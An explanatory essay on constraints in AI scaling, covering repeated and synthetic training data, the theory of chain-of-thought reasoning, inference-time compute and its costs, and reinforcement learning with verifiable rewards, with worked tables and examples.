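An epoch is one pass over the training text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, to measure the effect of repeating text. Training for up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as training on an equal amount of new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens for one epoch.

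Their formula for the value of repeated text is

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. The 15 comes from their experiments. The table shows D′ for one trillion unique tokens.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
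| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion |
| No limit | No limit | 16 trillion |

Too much repetition can cause overfitting, in which the model begins to memorise its training text and predicts new text less well. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise midway through training in models trained for 44 epochs, which their formula does not account for. Some developers stay within the safe range. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter model that made four passes over about 570 billion tokens of filtered web text in its first stage of training.

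Developers can also accept lower-quality text instead of repeating the best. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that a small, specialised dataset mixed into a larger one could tolerate as many as 15 to 20 repetitions. But slightly loosening the quality filter consistently worked better than repeating a narrow selection of the best text. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), language models can perform best when their training data isn't filtered.

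*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports the opposite for German. Models trained repeatedly on a dense, carefully filtered set of text kept a clear lead on benchmarks over a model trained on new, randomly chosen text. The type of filter and the size of the model may explain the difference, since small models have less capacity to spare for poor text.

If large models could use all the deduplicated web text instead of 10–40% of it, the usable stock would be 2.5 to 10 times larger. At the past growth rate of 2.4 times a year, this would postpone the shortage forecast for 2028 by roughly one to two and a half years.

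### Fixed text and ample compute

Public web text grows by about 3% a year, far more slowly than the compute used for pretraining. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how good a model could become if the amount of text were fixed and compute were unlimited. They used only 200 million tokens so that they could train models far larger than that amount of text would normally justify.

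With the usual methods, training for too many epochs increased the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay solved the problem. Weight decay continually pulls parameters towards zero, which discourages memorisation, and its best value for the largest models was over 30 times the standard one. With this change, larger models did better again, following a power law that levelled off at a loss of 3.43, compared with a best loss of 3.75 without it.

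Another improvement came from ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random parameters and sees the text in a different order, so it may pick up different patterns. The projected loss for an infinite number of infinitely large models was 3.17, which the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The best ensemble actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and it performed as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text.

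An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every model in it has to process every token. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model partly on text written by an ensemble of eight models of the same size. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

The gains held at up to 1.6 billion tokens, but frontier models train on roughly ten thousand times more. Even if the full factor of 5.17 applied at that scale, it would cover less than two years of growth at 2.4 times a year, and achieving it would take a great deal of compute.

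Newer work has made the approach more practical. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier recipes could produce a higher loss when given more compute, partly because they kept settings such as weight decay the same at every size. They derived rules for choosing these settings from small runs, and the rules still worked with up to 12 times the compute. On 100 million tokens, the loss was over 0.15 lower than with earlier recipes.

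In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next token both from normal text and from text with some words hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Weight decay removed most of the advantage that earlier studies had reported for diffusion models on repeated text.

They also found a flaw in the Chinchilla formula. It adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited training text, so it predicts that halving the text will raise the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. In their experiments, the large model's loss rose more. The formula may therefore underestimate how much a lack of text would hold back the largest models.

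### Text written by models

Developers can also have language models write training text, known as synthetic data. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote each of 164,000 web documents as a Wikipedia article, up to 32 times. The researchers then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and the rewrites. Its loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, the same improvement as using 1.48 times as much real text.

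The gains from plain rewriting levelled off at around 32 versions. The researchers did better by splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how each part leads to the next. This was equivalent to having 1.80 times as much text, and the gains showed fewer signs of levelling off.

The main weakness is that the rewriting model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had learned from far more text than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge it passed on. A company that has already used all the public text has no such outside source. The researchers expect the method to work without one, given enough compute, and cite other studies in which models improved using their own output. However, they did not test this by training the rewriting model from scratch.

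The best-known evidence against synthetic data comes from Shumailov and colleagues. As Villalobos and colleagues describe it, models can lose information about the original human text, so repeatedly training new models on earlier models' output makes the text increasingly uniform and unrealistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. The 2025 experiments on fixed text support this, since a model trained on real text and the output of an identical model did better than the model that produced the output.

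Synthetic data can extend a stock of human text, but the measured gains are less than twofold and come from very small models. Villalobos and colleagues consider the method most promising in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output. They are unsure whether it would work for ordinary prose.

### Better text or better models

Developers can also improve pretraining without more compute, by using better text or better model designs. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tried to measure how much each had contributed. For every year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run.

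Losses on different collections of text are not comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They measured each gain by how much less compute the newer text or recipe needed to reach the same score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better text had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

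They reported that the two gains were mostly independent, in which case the factors should multiply to about 44. But the newest text and recipe together improved on the 2019 pair by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, so the individual factors predict the combined gain poorly.

The test was also very small, with Chinchilla using almost 60,000 times as much compute as the largest run. Patel and Han warn that small models benefit more from carefully chosen text, while large ones may be able to learn from almost anything useful. Many changes to model design matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment of this size can't show. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on a collection called the Pile seemed to do much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because the Pile's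 scientific papers, patents and computer code were little help with general questions in English.

Patel and Han's estimate of the annual gain is well below the estimate of about threefold by Anson Ho and colleagues, partly because the two studies counted different things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that most software progress might actually be better data. It adds that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes to model design that work better at larger scale. Patel and Han were likely to miss changes of that kind.

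If better text has been the main source of gains, pretraining is also limited by the supply of good text. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can improve their selection from a fixed archive only so far. Patel and Han say that progress in pretraining would stall if synthetic data could not expand the supply. They did not test synthetic data, but say they have no particular reason to expect it to fail.

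## Reasoning in text at inference time

A model with fixed parameters can still give better answers if it does more computation on each question. The best-known way to do this is a chain of thought. Lunt acknowledged that this gets around the limit that a model's layers place on the number of sequential steps.

### A thousand lookups with a hundred layers

A prompt could contain a list of 5,000 numbered lines, each pointing to an earlier line. Line 5,000 reads "go to 4,996", line 4,996 reads "go to 4,987", and so on. The task is to start at line 5,000, follow 1,000 of these pointers and give the number of the line they lead to.

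Suppose the model has 100 layers and each layer looks up one line. The first layer finds 4,996, the second finds 4,987, and after 100 layers the model has followed 100 pointers and has to produce a token. Making the layers wider would not help, because each lookup can't start until the previous one has finished.

If the model can write, it writes "4,996" and starts a new forward pass. The number is now part of the text, so the next pass only has to read it and look up one more line. After writing 1,000 numbers, the model has its answer. The same 100 layers could follow 10,000 pointers by writing 10,000 numbers, as long as the text fits in the model's input.

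Pointers are a fairly easy case, however, because there is a shortcut. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) showed in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that 11 layers are in principle enough to follow 1,000 pointers. For every line on the list, the model first looks up where the line it names leads, which gives the destination two steps ahead. Repeating the lookup with the new destinations gives the destination four steps ahead, then eight, and ten rounds cover 1,024 steps. Transformers the researchers trained on a task of this kind learned a similar method.

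The shortcut works because each line can prepare its own jump without knowing whether the path will reach it. Many other problems have no known shortcut. In a companion article to their 2025 paper *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues give the example of balls bouncing in a box. A formula gives the position of a single ball at any later time. With five balls, every collision changes which collisions come next, and the only known way to find where the balls end up is to work through the collisions in order.

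### What the theory establishes

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of tokens it may write before answering. Their transformers have constant depth, meaning the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. The table gives their results, with the approximate number of written steps for an input of 1,000 tokens.

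| Growth in written steps | Steps for 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Little more than with none |
| Linear | 1,000 | Also any task that takes a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
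| Polynomial | Any fixed power of 1,000 | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits on transformers that write few or no steps depend on conjectures in complexity theory that most experts believe but nobody has proved. The positive results use a slightly modified transformer and show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the longest chains in the table would probably take too much computation with a large model.

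The serial scaling hypothesis applies this theory to progress in AI. According to Liu and colleagues, more parallel computation will not be enough to make progress on many important problems in reasoning, decision-making and physical simulation, which require more sequential steps. They call a problem "inherently serial" if circuits whose depth grows slowly with the size of the problem cannot solve it unless they are impossibly wide. By this definition, predicting the five balls is inherently serial, but the pointer task is not, because its shortcut needs few layers.

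The hypothesis concerns the hardest cases of each problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most cases that come up in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. People can also change the question. For example, predicting the temperature of a room doesn't take the long chain of steps needed to predict the position of every air particle in it. For some very hard problems, the main obstacle is the total amount of computation, which extra sequential steps alone would not overcome. This is closer to Lunt's objection about how much computation search requires.

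### Erasing the written steps

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models depend on the steps they write down. The task resembles tracking the order of five cups as someone repeatedly rearranges them. Each move is one of 60 permitted rearrangements, so a guess at the final order is right one time in 60. Small transformers that learned to write down the order after every move solved sequences of every length tested, from 8 to 128 moves. When the researchers erased these notes before the model answered, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Models trained without notes solved only short sequences, though extra layers let them follow somewhat longer ones.

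When the same researchers erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. The models had to write the steps in sequence, but could then get the answer from them in almost any order.

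The cup experiment is the stronger evidence because theory predicts the accuracy without notes. Nobody knows how well a transformer could do on AIME in a single pass. A model trained to reason first may also perform poorly when its chain of thought is empty, so the drop in accuracy probably overstates how much of each problem requires sequential steps.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) estimates how many steps in a row a model can take without writing anything readable. In models with public weights, this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Longer chains of thought have therefore probably supplied most of the recent growth in sequential steps. Looping a model's layers would be another way to add depth.

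### Longer chains, votes and checkers

Developers can spend inference-time compute on one long attempt or on several separate ones. Raschka (2026), in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, lists methods of both kinds, along with combinations such as searching a branching set of partial solutions. For a book chapter on these methods, he raised a base model's accuracy from about 15% to about 52%.

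In a long chain, the model can break a problem into parts, detect a mistake and try another approach. Models learn to use long chains well mainly through reinforcement learning. The chain has to fit within the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Some systems get around this limit by having the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary.

Majority voting runs the model several times on the same question and picks the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. With five attempts, the majority is right if at least three are right, which happens 68% of the time.

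| Votes | Each attempt right 60% of the time | Each attempt right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting makes a model more likely to return its most common answer, which helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. If there are many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Attempts by the same model are not independent, because they share its systematic errors. A model that scores 60% because it always solves the same 60% of the questions gains nothing from voting.

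Sampling many answers and checking each one can find correct answers that are much rarer than those voting can find. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 5% chance of being right, at least one will be right 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A program that runs tests on code or verifies a formal proof can then pick out the right answer. Voting would usually miss it if the model favoured a wrong answer.

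The checker has to be very accurate, though. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also 5% of the wrong ones. Of 100 attempts, it would accept about five right answers and five wrong ones, so a random choice among the accepted answers would be right only about half the time. That is still ten times the success rate of a single attempt, but far below 99.4%.

Neither voting nor checking lets an individual attempt reason for more steps. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck in which one long chain of reasoning did better than a vote among many short ones with the same total number of tokens.

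### Measured gains

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart of accuracy on AIME against inference-time compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimated from the chart that using 100 times as much compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. By this estimate, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 30 percentage points, and each doubling about 9. Ord considers this improvement typical of benchmarks that need a lot of reasoning, though some combinations of model and benchmark level off earlier. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and that the chart has few data points.

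Accuracy would rise steadily with the logarithm of compute if the questions varied enough in difficulty. For example, if a model needs up to 1,000 tokens for a third of the questions, up to 10,000 for another third and up to 100,000 for the rest, each tenfold increase in the token budget lets it solve another third. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same pattern from a more detailed model, which treats reasoning as a partly random path through a network of learned skills.

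Accuracy stops rising with compute at different points for different tasks. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 open models. On easier sets of mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off below about 10¹⁶ FLOP per question. On the harder AIME 2025 and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it kept rising at much higher compute. These curves compare different models, so the improvement comes partly from better models and partly from longer reasoning.

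In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested each of 12 models with larger and larger inference budgets. The models were released between April 2025 and April 2026, the newest being Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They could submit an answer, keep working and submit another. In half the runs on the five main benchmarks, the researchers told the model whether each submission was right. They counted a run as a success if any submission was right, even when the model couldn't know which one.

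The table shows results for the six models tested on all five main benchmarks. The gain is the improvement from raising the budget from the largest in common use to the one in the study. The last two columns compare one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. The ten runs count as a success if any one of them succeeded, which assumes a perfect checker.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
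|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

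These gains are smaller than Ord's summary suggests. A tenfold increase in budget added about 12 points on FrontierMath and about 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with the 30 in his summary. But the starting budgets were large, so the models may have made their fastest gains at smaller budgets. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because the test had only 12 problems.

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when the test ended at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on a set of hacking exercises were still improving at the end, at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off before the end of the test, while later ones generally kept improving. Newer models solved harder problems more consistently, but did not always need fewer tokens. The benefit of extra reasoning therefore depends on the model as well as the token budget, and a stall in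 training could limit that benefit.

Feedback made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they weren't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7. The differences on the other three benchmarks were not statistically significant.

Splitting the budget into ten shorter runs helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the models answered without tools and each attempt was short. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run, even though the comparison assumed a perfect checker, which favours separate attempts.

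### The cost of every answer

Spending on reasoning must grow exponentially to keep accuracy rising steadily, so further gains soon become expensive. If an answer costs 1 cent at 20% accuracy, then on Ord's estimate it would cost 10 cents at 50% and $1 at 80%. A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for longer reasoning on every question. In this example, answering a billion questions would cost $10 million at 20% accuracy and $1 billion at 80%. Ord therefore expects inference costs to be a lasting burden on progress.

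Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning can be expensive at first, but doubts that it stays expensive. It estimates "very roughly" that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell less than the token count did, by a factor of about 3 in eight months, or about 5 per year.

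Several trends contribute to this. Chips are getting cheaper per unit of computation, and better software gets more tokens out of each chip. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones and train models to reason more concisely. Models are also getting better at solving problems within a single forward pass, even though their depth has grown slowly, so some tasks that used to need a long chain of reasoning may soon need only a short one.

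At Epoch AI's rate, falling prices would offset a hundredfold increase in cost in two to three years. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, because below some size a model probably can't do general work. Small models trained to imitate large ones also tend to be brittle, and benchmarks may exaggerate their abilities. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very quickly, but that much of the progress in top scores has relied on more expensive models.

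Epoch AI's reply is convincing for a fixed task, such as one that costs $5,000 today and may cost $500 next year. It is less convincing for the best available performance, because each new level of performance is expensive at first. Part of the fall in cost comes from better training. If training stalled, cheaper chips and software could still reduce the price of longer reasoning, but there would be no new large models to train small ones on.

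Lower prices may not reduce total spending either, because people use more inference as it gets cheaper. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues expect total inference costs to keep growing for this reason. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts a compute shortage soon if current trends continue, especially for AI agents that work through long texts. The shortage would raise the price of the most capable models, though smaller ones might quickly match what those models can do today.

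Spending per task can rise because models are taking on larger tasks, not because they are less efficient. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, separates this from spending more on the same task. A model that builds a whole program will use more tokens than one that fixes a single error, just as a person would need more hours. For larger tasks, the model's cost should be compared with the cost of paying a person to do the same work. Redwood thinks that most recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable spending on inference.

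### Where extra reasoning helps less

Longer reasoning can't supply facts that a model never learned. In 2024, Narayanan and colleagues gave the example of translation into a language with little written text, where a model that never learned an idiom can't work it out by reasoning for longer. They expected large gains in mathematics and programming, where answers are clearly right or wrong, and much smaller ones in writing and translation.

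The HealthBench result partly fits this prediction, since using more than 600 times as many tokens added only 0.3 points. Yet the models' answers varied widely in quality, and ten separate attempts often included a good one. Without feedback, the models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues think missing knowledge may explain the weak gains, but so may the automatic grader or their test method.

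Models also get stuck repeating the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, 31% of the runs with feedback ended this way, even though the feedback showed that the answers were wrong. Only 0.3% ran out of tokens, so a larger token budget would have made little difference.

A very long chain also takes time to generate, almost three hours for a million tokens at 100 tokens a second. Extra chips can run many chains at once, but they can't divide up the steps of a single chain, because each token depends on the ones before it. Liu and colleagues therefore want hardware designers to put more effort into chips that finish each step sooner.

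## Reinforcement learning that trains the reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches models to use long chains of thought well. It requires problems whose answers can be checked, but not written solutions for the model to imitate, so a shortage of human text would not stop it directly.

### The training loop

In each round of training, the model makes several attempts at every problem in a batch. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 512 problems per round and 16 attempts at each. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the answer is code, and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. The updated model makes the attempts in the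 next round.

One common way to weight the attempts is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. An attempt's weight is its reward minus the average reward of all attempts at that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and the two right ones get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The table shows how the weights change with the number of right attempts.

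| Right attempts out of 8 | Average reward | Weight of each right attempt | Weight of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none |

The rarer a success is among the attempts at a problem, the more it changes the model. If the attempts all succeed or all fail, each gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

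Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, because the program checks only the final answer. A correct answer therefore also reinforces any mistakes the model made before reaching it, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument.

OpenAI's o1 came before DeepSeek's R1, but DeepSeek published its training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that rewarding correct final answers could lead a model to write long chains of thought. An experimental version, R1-Zero, went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on worked solutions. Its average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training, although DeepSeek had not set out to lengthen it. The training took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and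 colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

### Ord's estimate of the returns

OpenAI's announcement of o1 also included a chart of AIME accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared it with the chart for inference-time compute. Using 100 times as much training compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times as much inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%, so the training curve was about half as steep. Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much training compute, and matching the gain from three times as much inference compute takes 10 times as much.

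Later models fitted this rule fairly well. In a chart from OpenAI's o3 launch, a 10,000-fold increase in training compute raised accuracy on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. The o3 model had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, which needed about three times as many tokens to match it. But all these comparisons involve one company's models, and the training curves cover only competition mathematics.

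Such large increases were possible because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of total compute. The table shows how the total changes if pretraining uses 100 units.

| Compute for reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

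In July 2025, xAI showed a chart without numbers, from which Ord inferred that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. He thought other leading developers were close to that point. In October, he wrote that another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute might bring one more jump in reasoning ability, but that it would be the last one available at low cost.

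He also estimated that a gain as large as the one between successive GPT generations would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. This figure is much less reliable. He assumed that 100 times as much pretraining is worth 1,000 times as much inference, then converted the inference into reinforcement learning at the rate from the AIME charts. An error in either step would change the estimate by a large factor.

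In Ord's account, most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from making longer chains of thought useful. The first reasoning models did somewhat better than their base models when their answers were the same length, and better still when they used chains about 30 times longer.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How well does RL scale* objected that comparing the two slopes misses the purpose of the training. The commenter argued that more inference eventually stops helping a given model, and that reinforcement learning raises the level at which this happens. They asked whether Grok 4 without its reinforcement learning could match the finished model if it had 100 times as much inference. Ord agreed that the training makes more inference useful, but said his point was that developers have to pay for that inference as well as for the training. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that harder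 tasks often need more steps, and that reinforcement learning does not seem to fit more steps into each forward pass.

Another commenter pointed out that some skills can't be learned from existing text. Developers might therefore spend most of their compute on reinforcement learning even if it improved models less per unit of compute than pretraining. Once they ran out of text, they would have little choice, and progress would continue more slowly. On this view, Ord's estimate implies a slowdown but not a hard plateau.

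### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord offered a reason for the poor returns. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Identifying one token out of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. Late in pretraining, the model can already predict much of the text, so each token provides only about 3 bits.

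In reinforcement learning, a model may generate 10,000 tokens before a program marks its attempt right or wrong. The mark provides at most one bit of information, or 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the maximum would be a millionth of a bit per token. The mark provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time, because a more predictable result carries less information. At a success rate of 10%, it provides 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08.

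These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Marks for partial success would provide more information. A bit about whether a solution worked may also be worth far more than a bit about the exact wording of a hasty website comment. Another commenter made a similar point about o3, which was clearly better than o1 when both thought for the same time, even though only a tiny share of the information in its parameters can have come from reinforcement learning.

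The argument also doesn't explain the slope. If an attempt always yielded a ten-thousandth as much information as the same amount of pretraining, the developer would need 10,000 times the compute for any given gain. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the whole curve to the right without making it less steep. A commenter whom Ord calls Jacob pointed this out, and Ord accepted that his own explanation did not give the curve the right shape.

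One partial explanation for the shallow slope is that attempts grow longer during training. If their length increases in proportion to the number of training steps, compute increases with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If gains depend on the logarithm of the number of steps, this alone would halve the slope of gains against the logarithm of compute. Developers could limit the effect by controlling the length.

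Jacob also suspected that the models in the charts had overfitted to a limited set of problems, which better data could fix. He guessed that matching the gain from 100 times as much pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, far less than the million times Ord gave. Both figures are estimates, but they differ enough to affect whether a developer could afford such a gain.

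### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns in controlled experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most of them, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set several times, and tested it on another 1,000. The share of correct attempts followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

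R is the pass rate after training with compute C, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. The table uses the invented values R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, M = 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 |
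| 100,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 |

Extrapolating from the first three rows would give about 73% in the fourth. Ord likewise assumes that the straight lines in OpenAI's charts are the middle part of an S-shaped curve, so his rule could be too optimistic for much larger training runs.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results of the second 50,000. This extrapolation only doubled the compute, however. In later experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the accuracy of such forecasts depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

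The ceiling also changes with the training recipe. Using greater numerical precision in the model's last step raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer attempts and larger batches raised it too, although both slowed progress at first. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. After the researchers combined their best choices, reversing any one of them mostly affected the speed of learning and barely changed the ceiling, so further improvements may be harder to find.

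Some ceiling is inevitable in these experiments because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, and the models kept practising on the same problems. The ceiling is therefore not a limit on ability in general. When a model has learned what it can from one set of problems, developers can give it harder ones or start from a better base model. Developers must keep making such changes to sustain progress, because more compute with the same recipe and problems eventually adds almost nothing.

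### New ability or easier access

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it might only make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right.

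Training can make a model much better on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on one attempt, pass@1, rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its pass@256 is 96%. The trained model's pass@256 is 50%, because it never solves B.

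Yue and colleagues compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

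Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest mathematics problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the easier of the two problem sets, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. Guessing is also hard to credit for the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

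Yue and colleagues also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, which gave similar results. But training a model on solutions written by a stronger one raised its success rate at every number of attempts, so the test can detect an expansion of ability. Longer reinforcement learning might still produce one. They left that question open, and some of the models they tested had trained on fairly easy problems.

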